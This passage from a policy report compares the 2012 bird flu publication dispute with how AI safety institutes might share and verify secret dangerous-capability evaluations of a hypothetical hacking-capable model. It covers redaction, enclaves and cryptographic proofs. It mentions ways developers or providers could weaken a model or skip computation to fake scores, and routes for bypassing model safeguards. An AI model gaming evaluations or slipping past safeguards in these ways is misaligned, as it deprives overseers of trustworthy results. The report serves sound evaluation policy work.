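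Laboratories that monitor bird flu could use those details to look for the dangerous mutations in poultry samples, and vaccine makers could use them to prepare. The journals agreed to consider shorter versions only if the government found a way to give the full versions to people with a good reason to want them, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012).

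The government never found one. GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) explains that the two teams lost the export exemption for openly shared research when they agreed to hold back details, so both American and Dutch controls applied. When the board met again in March 2012, the organisers needed export licences from both governments before foreign experts in the room could read the new drafts. The experts got paper copies and had to hand them back.

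There was also no body with the authority to choose recipients for all the countries involved, since one team was Dutch and the journals had readers everywhere, according to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*. In February, experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that they couldn't quickly set up a system for selective sharing (CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*) and recommended full publication.

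### Why the board changed its mind

At the March meeting the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The new drafts did not appear to help anyone do harm in the near future, partly because the viruses described did not seem both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New evidence suggested that knowing the mutations might help with monitoring outbreaks. The majority also feared that other countries would see the United States as hiding information that could protect public health, and would stop cooperating.

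The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse. They also doubted the benefits, because global bird flu monitoring was too slow to catch a dangerous strain before it spread. Both sides had heard a classified briefing about the security risks, so outsiders couldn't check all the evidence behind either view.

The lack of a channel for restricted sharing also affected the vote. Michael Imperiale, a board member, said officials had told the board that it wouldn't be possible to share the details with only some people, which left a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In its later account, however, the board described the government as still looking for a way to share them selectively. In either case, the board couldn't choose the option it had first recommended.

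AI institutes should build the channel before they need it. Suppose Heron finds a way to break into power stations, and the Americans want to tell ten governments but not the public. If they only then start working out who may receive the details, under which licence and over which network, the model may be on sale before they finish. Britain and Canada's agreement to use intelligence channels for sensitive reporting is a start, but it covers only two of the ten governments.

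In November 2012 the board also proposed four tests for restricting a result about H5N1, and they suit hacking fairly well. The research must have produced something that could do substantial harm, the harm must be possible soon, defences must be inadequate, and misuse must require little further information or skill. A transcript in which Heron attacks an unfixed flaw probably meets all four. Once the maker has fixed the flaw and customers have installed the repair, the transcript no longer meets the third test, and the institute could consider publishing it. A score alone never meets the fourth test. The board accepted that its tests required judgement and that some results might call for restriction without meeting all four.

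But a flu mutation stays dangerous for years, while many software flaws last only until the next update. The board also took four months to review two papers. AI institutes produce results much faster, so they would need rules that staff could apply without convening a panel each time.

### A licence to publish

After the American decision, Fouchier's paper was still subject to Dutch export controls. H5N1 was on the EU's control list, and the Dutch government told him that he needed an export licence to send the manuscript to *Science*, an American journal. According to *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015), officials saw the licence requirement as the only instrument available. They had to act before he submitted the paper, because afterwards the American constitution would protect the journal's right to print it.

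Fouchier said he would never apply for an export permit, because he didn't want to set a precedent (CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). Exporting without one could have brought up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. He applied under protest after an international meeting in The Hague on 23 April 2012. Henk Bleker, the junior minister responsible, had told the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, that the permit requirement was not a publication ban. But a government that can refuse a permit can at least delay publication and perhaps prevent it. Kawaoka's paper came out in early May and Fouchier's in late June.

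Bleker granted the licence on 27 April. In *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, Bleker (2012) told parliament that he had taken into account the American board's advice and the US government's decision to follow it. The Dutch government therefore based its own legal decision partly on a divided vote in another country. An AI institute without access to classified evidence would probably also defer to the Americans.

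It was also unclear what the licence was supposed to prevent. The EU rules apply to exports from the EU, and the European Society for Virology (ESV, 2015) noted that nobody knew whether Fouchier would have needed permission to publish in a European journal, which anyone in the world could also have read.

Erasmus Medical Center took the government to court, arguing that Fouchier's work was basic scientific research, which the EU rules exempt, and that his methods were already public. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It held that making the virus spread through the air was "a practical goal" and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their research was basic (CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*). It also found that the paper went beyond known methods. According to Enemark (2017, *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export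 Regulations*), the fact that *Science* was willing to publish the paper was evidence that it contained something new.

In 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling without deciding who was right. Fouchier had applied for and received a licence, so the centre had suffered no damage and had no case. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that the Dutch government nonetheless felt vindicated. In the following parliamentary session, the government still told the Tweede Kamer that researchers had obligations under export law before publishing such results. Van der Bruggen thought the legal basis remained unclear.

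An evaluator in Europe therefore can't rely on either side's reading of the law. If a court followed the Haarlem reasoning, a detailed paper on getting a model to write exploits might need a licence, because the case for treating AI evaluations as basic research is even weaker than it was for Fouchier's work.

The case also showed that control lists can miss new threats. H7N9, another bird flu virus, began killing people in China in 2013, and Fouchier pointed out that he could freely publish similar work on it because it wasn't on the EU list. Legislators will have the same problem with AI, because new abilities appear faster than committees can describe them.

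### An option between secrecy and publication

Enemark proposes a permit for "targeted export". A researcher would give the government a list of recipients, and the government could approve sending them the full findings without allowing publication. This fits the H5N1 problem well, because fairly few public health laboratories needed to know the mutations. It would also suit an institute that wanted to send Heron's transcripts to a few people who defend power networks in other countries.

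Enemark would then have the government send the findings to diplomats from every state in the Biological Weapons Convention, so that none could accuse it of secretly developing a weapon. This restriction is strange because almost every country belongs to the convention. It might keep the details from a lone terrorist, but a hostile government would receive them. An AI institute would do better to tell other countries that the permit exists and what kind of finding it covers, without sharing the finding itself.

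Burns (2012), an export lawyer, preferred to protect truly sensitive information through classification rather than export law. He worried that applying export controls to information would lead to endless arguments about what counts as research. But American classification covers only the government's own information, so it excludes most of what a Dutch medical centre, an AI company or an independent evaluator produces.

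After 2012, American officials tried to deal with the problem earlier by reviewing risky experiments before funding them. Epstein notes that every version of this policy through 2024 has covered only government-funded research. That makes it a weak template for AI, because private companies fund nearly all frontier models.

### Who may touch the virus, and who may see the data

Since 2001, American law has also barred "restricted persons" from possessing select agents, the dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins on a government list. Most of the grounds concern a person's history, such as a serious criminal conviction, but one concerns nationality. Citizens of countries that the State Department designates as sponsors of terrorism can't handle these agents unless they are permanent residents of the United States. An Iranian on a student visa, for example, would need a green card before applying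 to work with H5N1 there.

Everyone else has to pass an FBI check, including American citizens. This is much closer to individual vetting than CAISSI's hiring rule is. A Canadian virologist can get permission to handle a deadly virus in an American laboratory, but CAISSI can't hire that virologist to test whether a chatbot can provide information about such a virus.

There is some evidence that checking citizens is worthwhile. The FBI concluded that an American army scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Some scientists dispute this, but if the FBI was right, a nationality bar would not have prevented the attack.

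The select agent rules control samples but did not determine who could read Fouchier's paper. For AI, the closest equivalent to a sample is the weights of a helpful-only model. Barring a short list of nationalities and vetting everyone else might work for people who handle those weights. It would work less well for elicitation methods, which people carry in their heads. It also assumes that a government agency has time to vet evaluators before the model's release.

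Health data has different rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has controlled-access databases that hold sensitive information such as volunteers' genomes. In April 2025 it stopped access for institutions in six places it considers a concern: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The restriction depends on where an institution is, so a Chinese citizen at a university in Boston can still apply, but an American working in Shanghai can't.

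| Rule | What decides access | Who can still get in | Who can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, since December 2024 | Employer | A Russian at an Italian institute | An Italian at a Moscow institute |
| US rule on listed pathogens | Citizenship and residence status, then a check | An Iranian with a green card, if the FBI approves | An Iranian on a student visa |
| NIH databases | Location of the institution | A Chinese researcher in Boston, if NIH approves | An American researcher in Shanghai |
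| CAISSI jobs | Citizenship | A US citizen with relatives in Shanghai | A Canadian |

The NIH rule is easy to enforce because the database's staff can see which institution is applying. It is also crude, because a researcher in Boston can break the terms of use by emailing a table to a colleague in Beijing, and probably no one would notice. The rule would suit an AI institute that offers remote access to its private tasks, as long as the institute keeps logs and blocks downloads.

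### Trading samples for vaccines

Flu researchers depend on countries with outbreaks to send them viruses. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing its H5N1 samples because foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework to restore the exchange. Countries send samples of potentially pandemic flu to a network of laboratories. A vaccine company must sign a contract promising benefits in return before it can receive samples. For example, it can promise to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO or sell that share at an affordable price. Manufacturers also help pay for the network.

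During the dispute over Fouchier's paper, according to Enemark, NIH director Francis Collins warned the advisory board that withholding the methods might jeopardise the framework. Countries that had supplied the viruses would see rich countries keeping the results. American scientists could then have lost access to samples they needed for later research.

In May 2025 WHO's members adopted a pandemic agreement that also covers other diseases. Participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. But members left the detailed rules for sharing pathogens to an annex, and countries can't sign the agreement until members adopt the annex. The United States, which has many of the leading drug companies, took no part in the final negotiations and left WHO in January 2026.

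The International Network could borrow the idea of agreeing on the benefits first. A developer that wanted to use the institutes' private tasks for its own testing could first promise to show every member the results, or at least a warning, by a fixed date. Members such as Kenya then wouldn't have to ask for this information as a favour each time.

But Kenya has much less to trade with than Indonesia had. Dangerous flu strains often emerge in poorer countries, and vaccine companies need samples of them. A few companies in the United States and China build the frontier AI models, and they don't need anything comparable from Kenya. Kenya's institute can offer language skills and evidence about attacks on its own networks, and its government can offer access to the Kenyan market. These have some value, but withholding them wouldn't stop anyone from building a model.

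The flu framework also has a gap like the one open-weight models create. A company can design some vaccines from a published genetic sequence without receiving a sample, so it may never have to sign the contract. Likewise, a developer that can test its model on ExploitBench has less reason to promise anything in exchange for an institute's private tasks.

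## Can a result be checked without revealing the secret behind it?

The advisers who reviewed the bird flu papers had no way to let a few foreign scientists check the work without giving them the methods. AI evaluators have more options, because testing a model is a computation, and people can sometimes check a computation without seeing everything that went into it. An evaluator can publish only a conclusion or a redacted summary, send the test to the model's host, run a secret test on a secret model inside protected hardware, or ask for a cryptographic proof of the score.

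### How much can a partner confirm?

Suppose the Americans expand the Heron test to 200 secret tasks and set the warning line at 50%. Heron solves 124, or 62%. If the tasks are a fair sample of similar tasks, the standard error (roughly, how much the score would typically vary between samples) is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200), or about 3.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 69%, so Heron is clearly over the line.

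The Americans then give Canada's institute 50 fresh tasks of the same kind, and the company lets it query Heron. With 50 tasks, the Canadian score has a standard error of about 7 points. Both scores are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is √(3.4² + 6.9²), or about 7.7 points. If both teams tested properly, the Canadian score should be within 15 points of 62% about 95% of the time, so Heron should solve 24 to 38 tasks. If it solved only 20, the two teams probably used different settings, different versions of the model or tasks of different difficulty.

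| What the Canadians receive | What it tells them | What they can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| "Heron crossed the line" | Heron solved more than 100 of the 200 tasks | Nothing |
| The score, 124 of 200 | A true rate of about 55% to 68%, if the test was honest | That 62% is too far above the line to be luck |
| 50 fresh tasks, of which Heron solves 31 | A true rate of about 48% to 74% | That the American score is plausible, but not that Heron is over the line |

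A matching score is fairly weak evidence. If Heron's true rate were 50% and the Americans had exaggerated, the Canadians would still see 24 or more successes about two-thirds of the time. They would need at least 32 successes to show on their own, with 95% confidence, that Heron is above the threshold. If the true rate is 62%, they have only about a 44% chance of getting that many.

### Publishing less

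To make a redacted summary, the evaluator writes the full report and marks every passage that would reveal a task, a company secret or classified information. The evaluator then replaces each marked passage with a short reason for the cut and states whether the conclusion depends on the missing material. Ideally, an outsider with permission to read both versions confirms that statement. ISED, the Canadian ministry, wants evaluators to report enough for readers to understand and trust a result.

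Redaction requires little except staff time, and evaluators already use it for the most advanced models, as METR did in its October 2026 report on Anthropic. But readers have to trust the evaluator, and short answers can reveal more than they seem to. If the Americans were willing to say whether Heron's score had passed any threshold the Canadians named, the Canadians could work out the exact score with eight questions.

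The Americans could also let the Canadians audit the original run. They would first send a digital fingerprint of each of the 200 transcripts, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The Canadians would then ask to see 50 transcripts chosen at random. If the Americans had raised a score of 104 to 124 by recording 20 failures as successes, the Canadians would have only about a 0.2% chance of missing all 20. This is a much better check on honesty than 50 fresh tasks, but it reveals a quarter of the secret test.

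### Sending the test to the model's host

An evaluator can send its prompts to the company that runs the model, so the weights never leave the company. The two sides sign a contract, the company opens an account and may promise not to keep logs, and the evaluator's software sends the prompts and collects the answers. Outside evaluators usually test closed models this way, including the largest ones, and it costs little more than ordinary use. Whether such remote access counts as an export is a separate legal question. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the older trade-off, in which either the evaluator hands over its prompts or the developer hands over its weights.

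The evaluator has to trust the company with the prompts, and even an honest company might accidentally include them in its training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in about half of 31 models.

The evaluator also can't see which model is answering. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could secretly save money, such as using a smaller model or skipping some layers. A developer that wanted a low hacking score could weaken Heron in the same ways.

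The company takes risks too. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set them out in an access-risk matrix for RUSI, a British defence think tank. Each row of the matrix is a kind of access and each column is something that could go wrong. "High" means that the access is a main route to the harm, and an attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access makes the harm meaningfully easier, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. This is part of the matrix, with a dash where it gives no rating:

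| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | High |

A developer can look up the access an evaluator wants and choose protections against the worst risks. If the Canadians only want to question Heron, the main risk is that they find a way past its safeguards, and the company could require them to report any such discovery privately. If they want to train Heron further on hacking problems, the company could confine that work to an isolated copy. The last row, on evaluation data, matters for institutes that share with one another. Hurel and colleagues consider this one of the safer kinds of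 access overall, but still rate the risk of accidental exposure as high.

The ratings are judgements based on research, public incidents and discussions with 39 experts, not measured probabilities, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project. The matrix covers closed models and private evaluators, so a government institute would have to adapt it. It also deals mostly with dangers to the developer, and much less with the danger that an evaluator's secret tasks will leak to the company it is testing.

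### A secret test on a secret model

Protected hardware, such as an enclave, could keep both sides' secrets. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer. The computer's chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software running in the enclave, using secret numbers that the manufacturer put in the chip. Outsiders can check the signature to confirm that the machine is running the agreed program.

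Under the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the Heron test would go like this:

1. The American institute and the company agree on a test, and one of them rents an enclave. Renting it gives that side the power to switch it off, but no view inside.
2. Each side checks the signed fingerprint of the software.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side gives the other a fake version of its model or test to practise with.
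4. The company uploads Heron and the institute uploads its tasks, both encrypted.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may hide parts of its own, but the hidden parts can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for this purpose, tried it in 2024 with AISI and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they tested GPT-2, a small model, on five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Computation took 71 seconds, and most of the rest was spent preparing and approving the test. The model and the data were both public, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,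 frontier-class AI model* acknowledges, so the test put no real secret at risk.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a prototype for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, as a way to publish signed results in a public registry. Users could later check that the model they are dealing with is one that passed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) still considered large efficiency gains necessary before enclaves could handle frontier models.

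On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial with real secrets. It put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller closed models, in an enclave with a single Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI, an independent auditing institute, tested the model with prompts from MLCommons, a group that makes AI benchmarks. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google could not see the prompts or the answers, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

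The trial shows that a government institute can test a foreign company's closed model this way without either side revealing its secrets to the other. Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the trial can't be used to judge how safe Gemini is.

The trial also required more trust in Google than the design is meant to need. An enclave should be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together to break it, but Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services also checked the chip's signature. Some of Google's code was too hard to replace with open code in the time available, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Renting the enclave from another company would remove some of Google's roles, but the uninspected code would remain.

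Nvidia's researchers put the slowdown from the protected hardware at under 5%, but Trask and colleagues did not measure it in the trial. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. Frontier models also need many chips working together, and the timing of messages between those chips could reveal something about a model. Attackers have broken earlier kinds of enclave.

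A hacking test would be harder to run than the Gemini test, in which the model only had to answer prompts. Heron needs tools and target computers inside the enclave, cut off from the internet, so each side would have much more software to inspect.

CAISI, the American centre, has shown interest in the technique. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) reports that CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 on testing models when the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential, including for national security reasons. The announcement does not mention any particular trial.

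### Proving a score with mathematics

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and computes a proof that those weights produced a given answer from a given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights, and a "zero-knowledge" proof reveals nothing about them except that they produced that answer. To prove that Heron scored 124 out of 200, the developer would have to prove that the model produced every answer, and that the answers were marked and the marks added correctly.

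These proofs used to be impractically slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 44 minutes to prove a single token from Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter version. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a sequence of 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a model more than four times that size, in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for about six cents. That is still 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens without a proof. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so they suit only open-weight models.

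Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and works on a much larger model. According to Solberg, it proves output from Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token. It handles 1,024 tokens at a time, and by default each proof checks only the token that follows them.

Both systems generate proofs for a slightly altered version of the model. Models normally compute with decimal numbers, which different hardware may round differently, so the same prompt may not always produce the same answer. Sable and FlashProve use whole numbers, which give the same answer every time. Solberg's altered version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token at only 86% of positions in a standard text. The effect on test scores may be small, because two other altered models scored within two points of the originals on two well-known benchmarks.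 But a hacking task takes many steps, and one different command could determine whether Heron finds the flag.

Other researchers check only samples of the computation. Song's system works with the original model, but at its default settings a provider could skip almost half the work on every answer and still pass the check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof of Llama 2, but its proofs include some of the model's weights.

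A proof is practical for short questions but not yet for a test like Heron's. At Sable's speed, proving 200 questions of 4,096 tokens each would take about five hours on one chip and cost $13. If each of the 200 hacking tasks used a million tokens, the same chip would need at least 52 days, at a cost of a little over $3,000. That is affordable, but the longest sequence Solberg proved was only 16,384 tokens. The proof would also cover only the model, so the Canadians would still have to trust the simulated computers that Heron attacked.

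A proof doesn't hide the test from the developer either, because the developer has to run the prompts to compute the proof. An evaluator that wants to keep its tasks secret from the developer would still need an enclave. No public trial appears to have proved a frontier model's score on a secret test of dangerous abilities.

### A correct score can still mislead

Japan's first score for GLM-5.3 was far too low because the settings were wrong, and none of these methods would have caught the mistake. An enclave would have signed the score, and a cryptographic proof would have confirmed that the model produced the answers behind it.

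The Canadians could have the same problem with Heron. If they put their own weak prompts into an enclave, they would get a low score with a valid signature. The Americans could also load their elicitation software into it and keep the software hidden. That would give a better score for Heron, but the Canadians wouldn't learn how to get the best performance from the next model.

A verified score also doesn't show that the tasks were a good test. Suppose most of the 200 tasks could be solved by finding a password left in a file. The 62% would be accurate, but it would be weak evidence of whether Heron could break into a power station. The 50 fresh tasks wouldn't reveal the problem if the same people wrote them in the same way. Canadian experts would need to read some of the tasks, or write their own and accept that a different score might only mean that theirs were harder or easier.

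Hiding information does not by itself satisfy the law. An order like the Commerce Department's in June 2026 would have stopped Singapore's test of Gemini, even though the weights stayed hidden. People who review the code before a test may also be reading controlled technology, and they would need clearances on a classified project.

Enclaves could be especially useful for classified tests, because the company's staff wouldn't have to see the tasks. The government and Anthropic avoided a similar problem by building the nuclear question filter from invented conversations. Before an enclave could be used, the agency that owned the tasks would have to approve the machine for classified material and decide whether the score itself was secret. Officials may be more willing to license a test if only a score will leave the machine, but the institutes would need the license before the model arrived.
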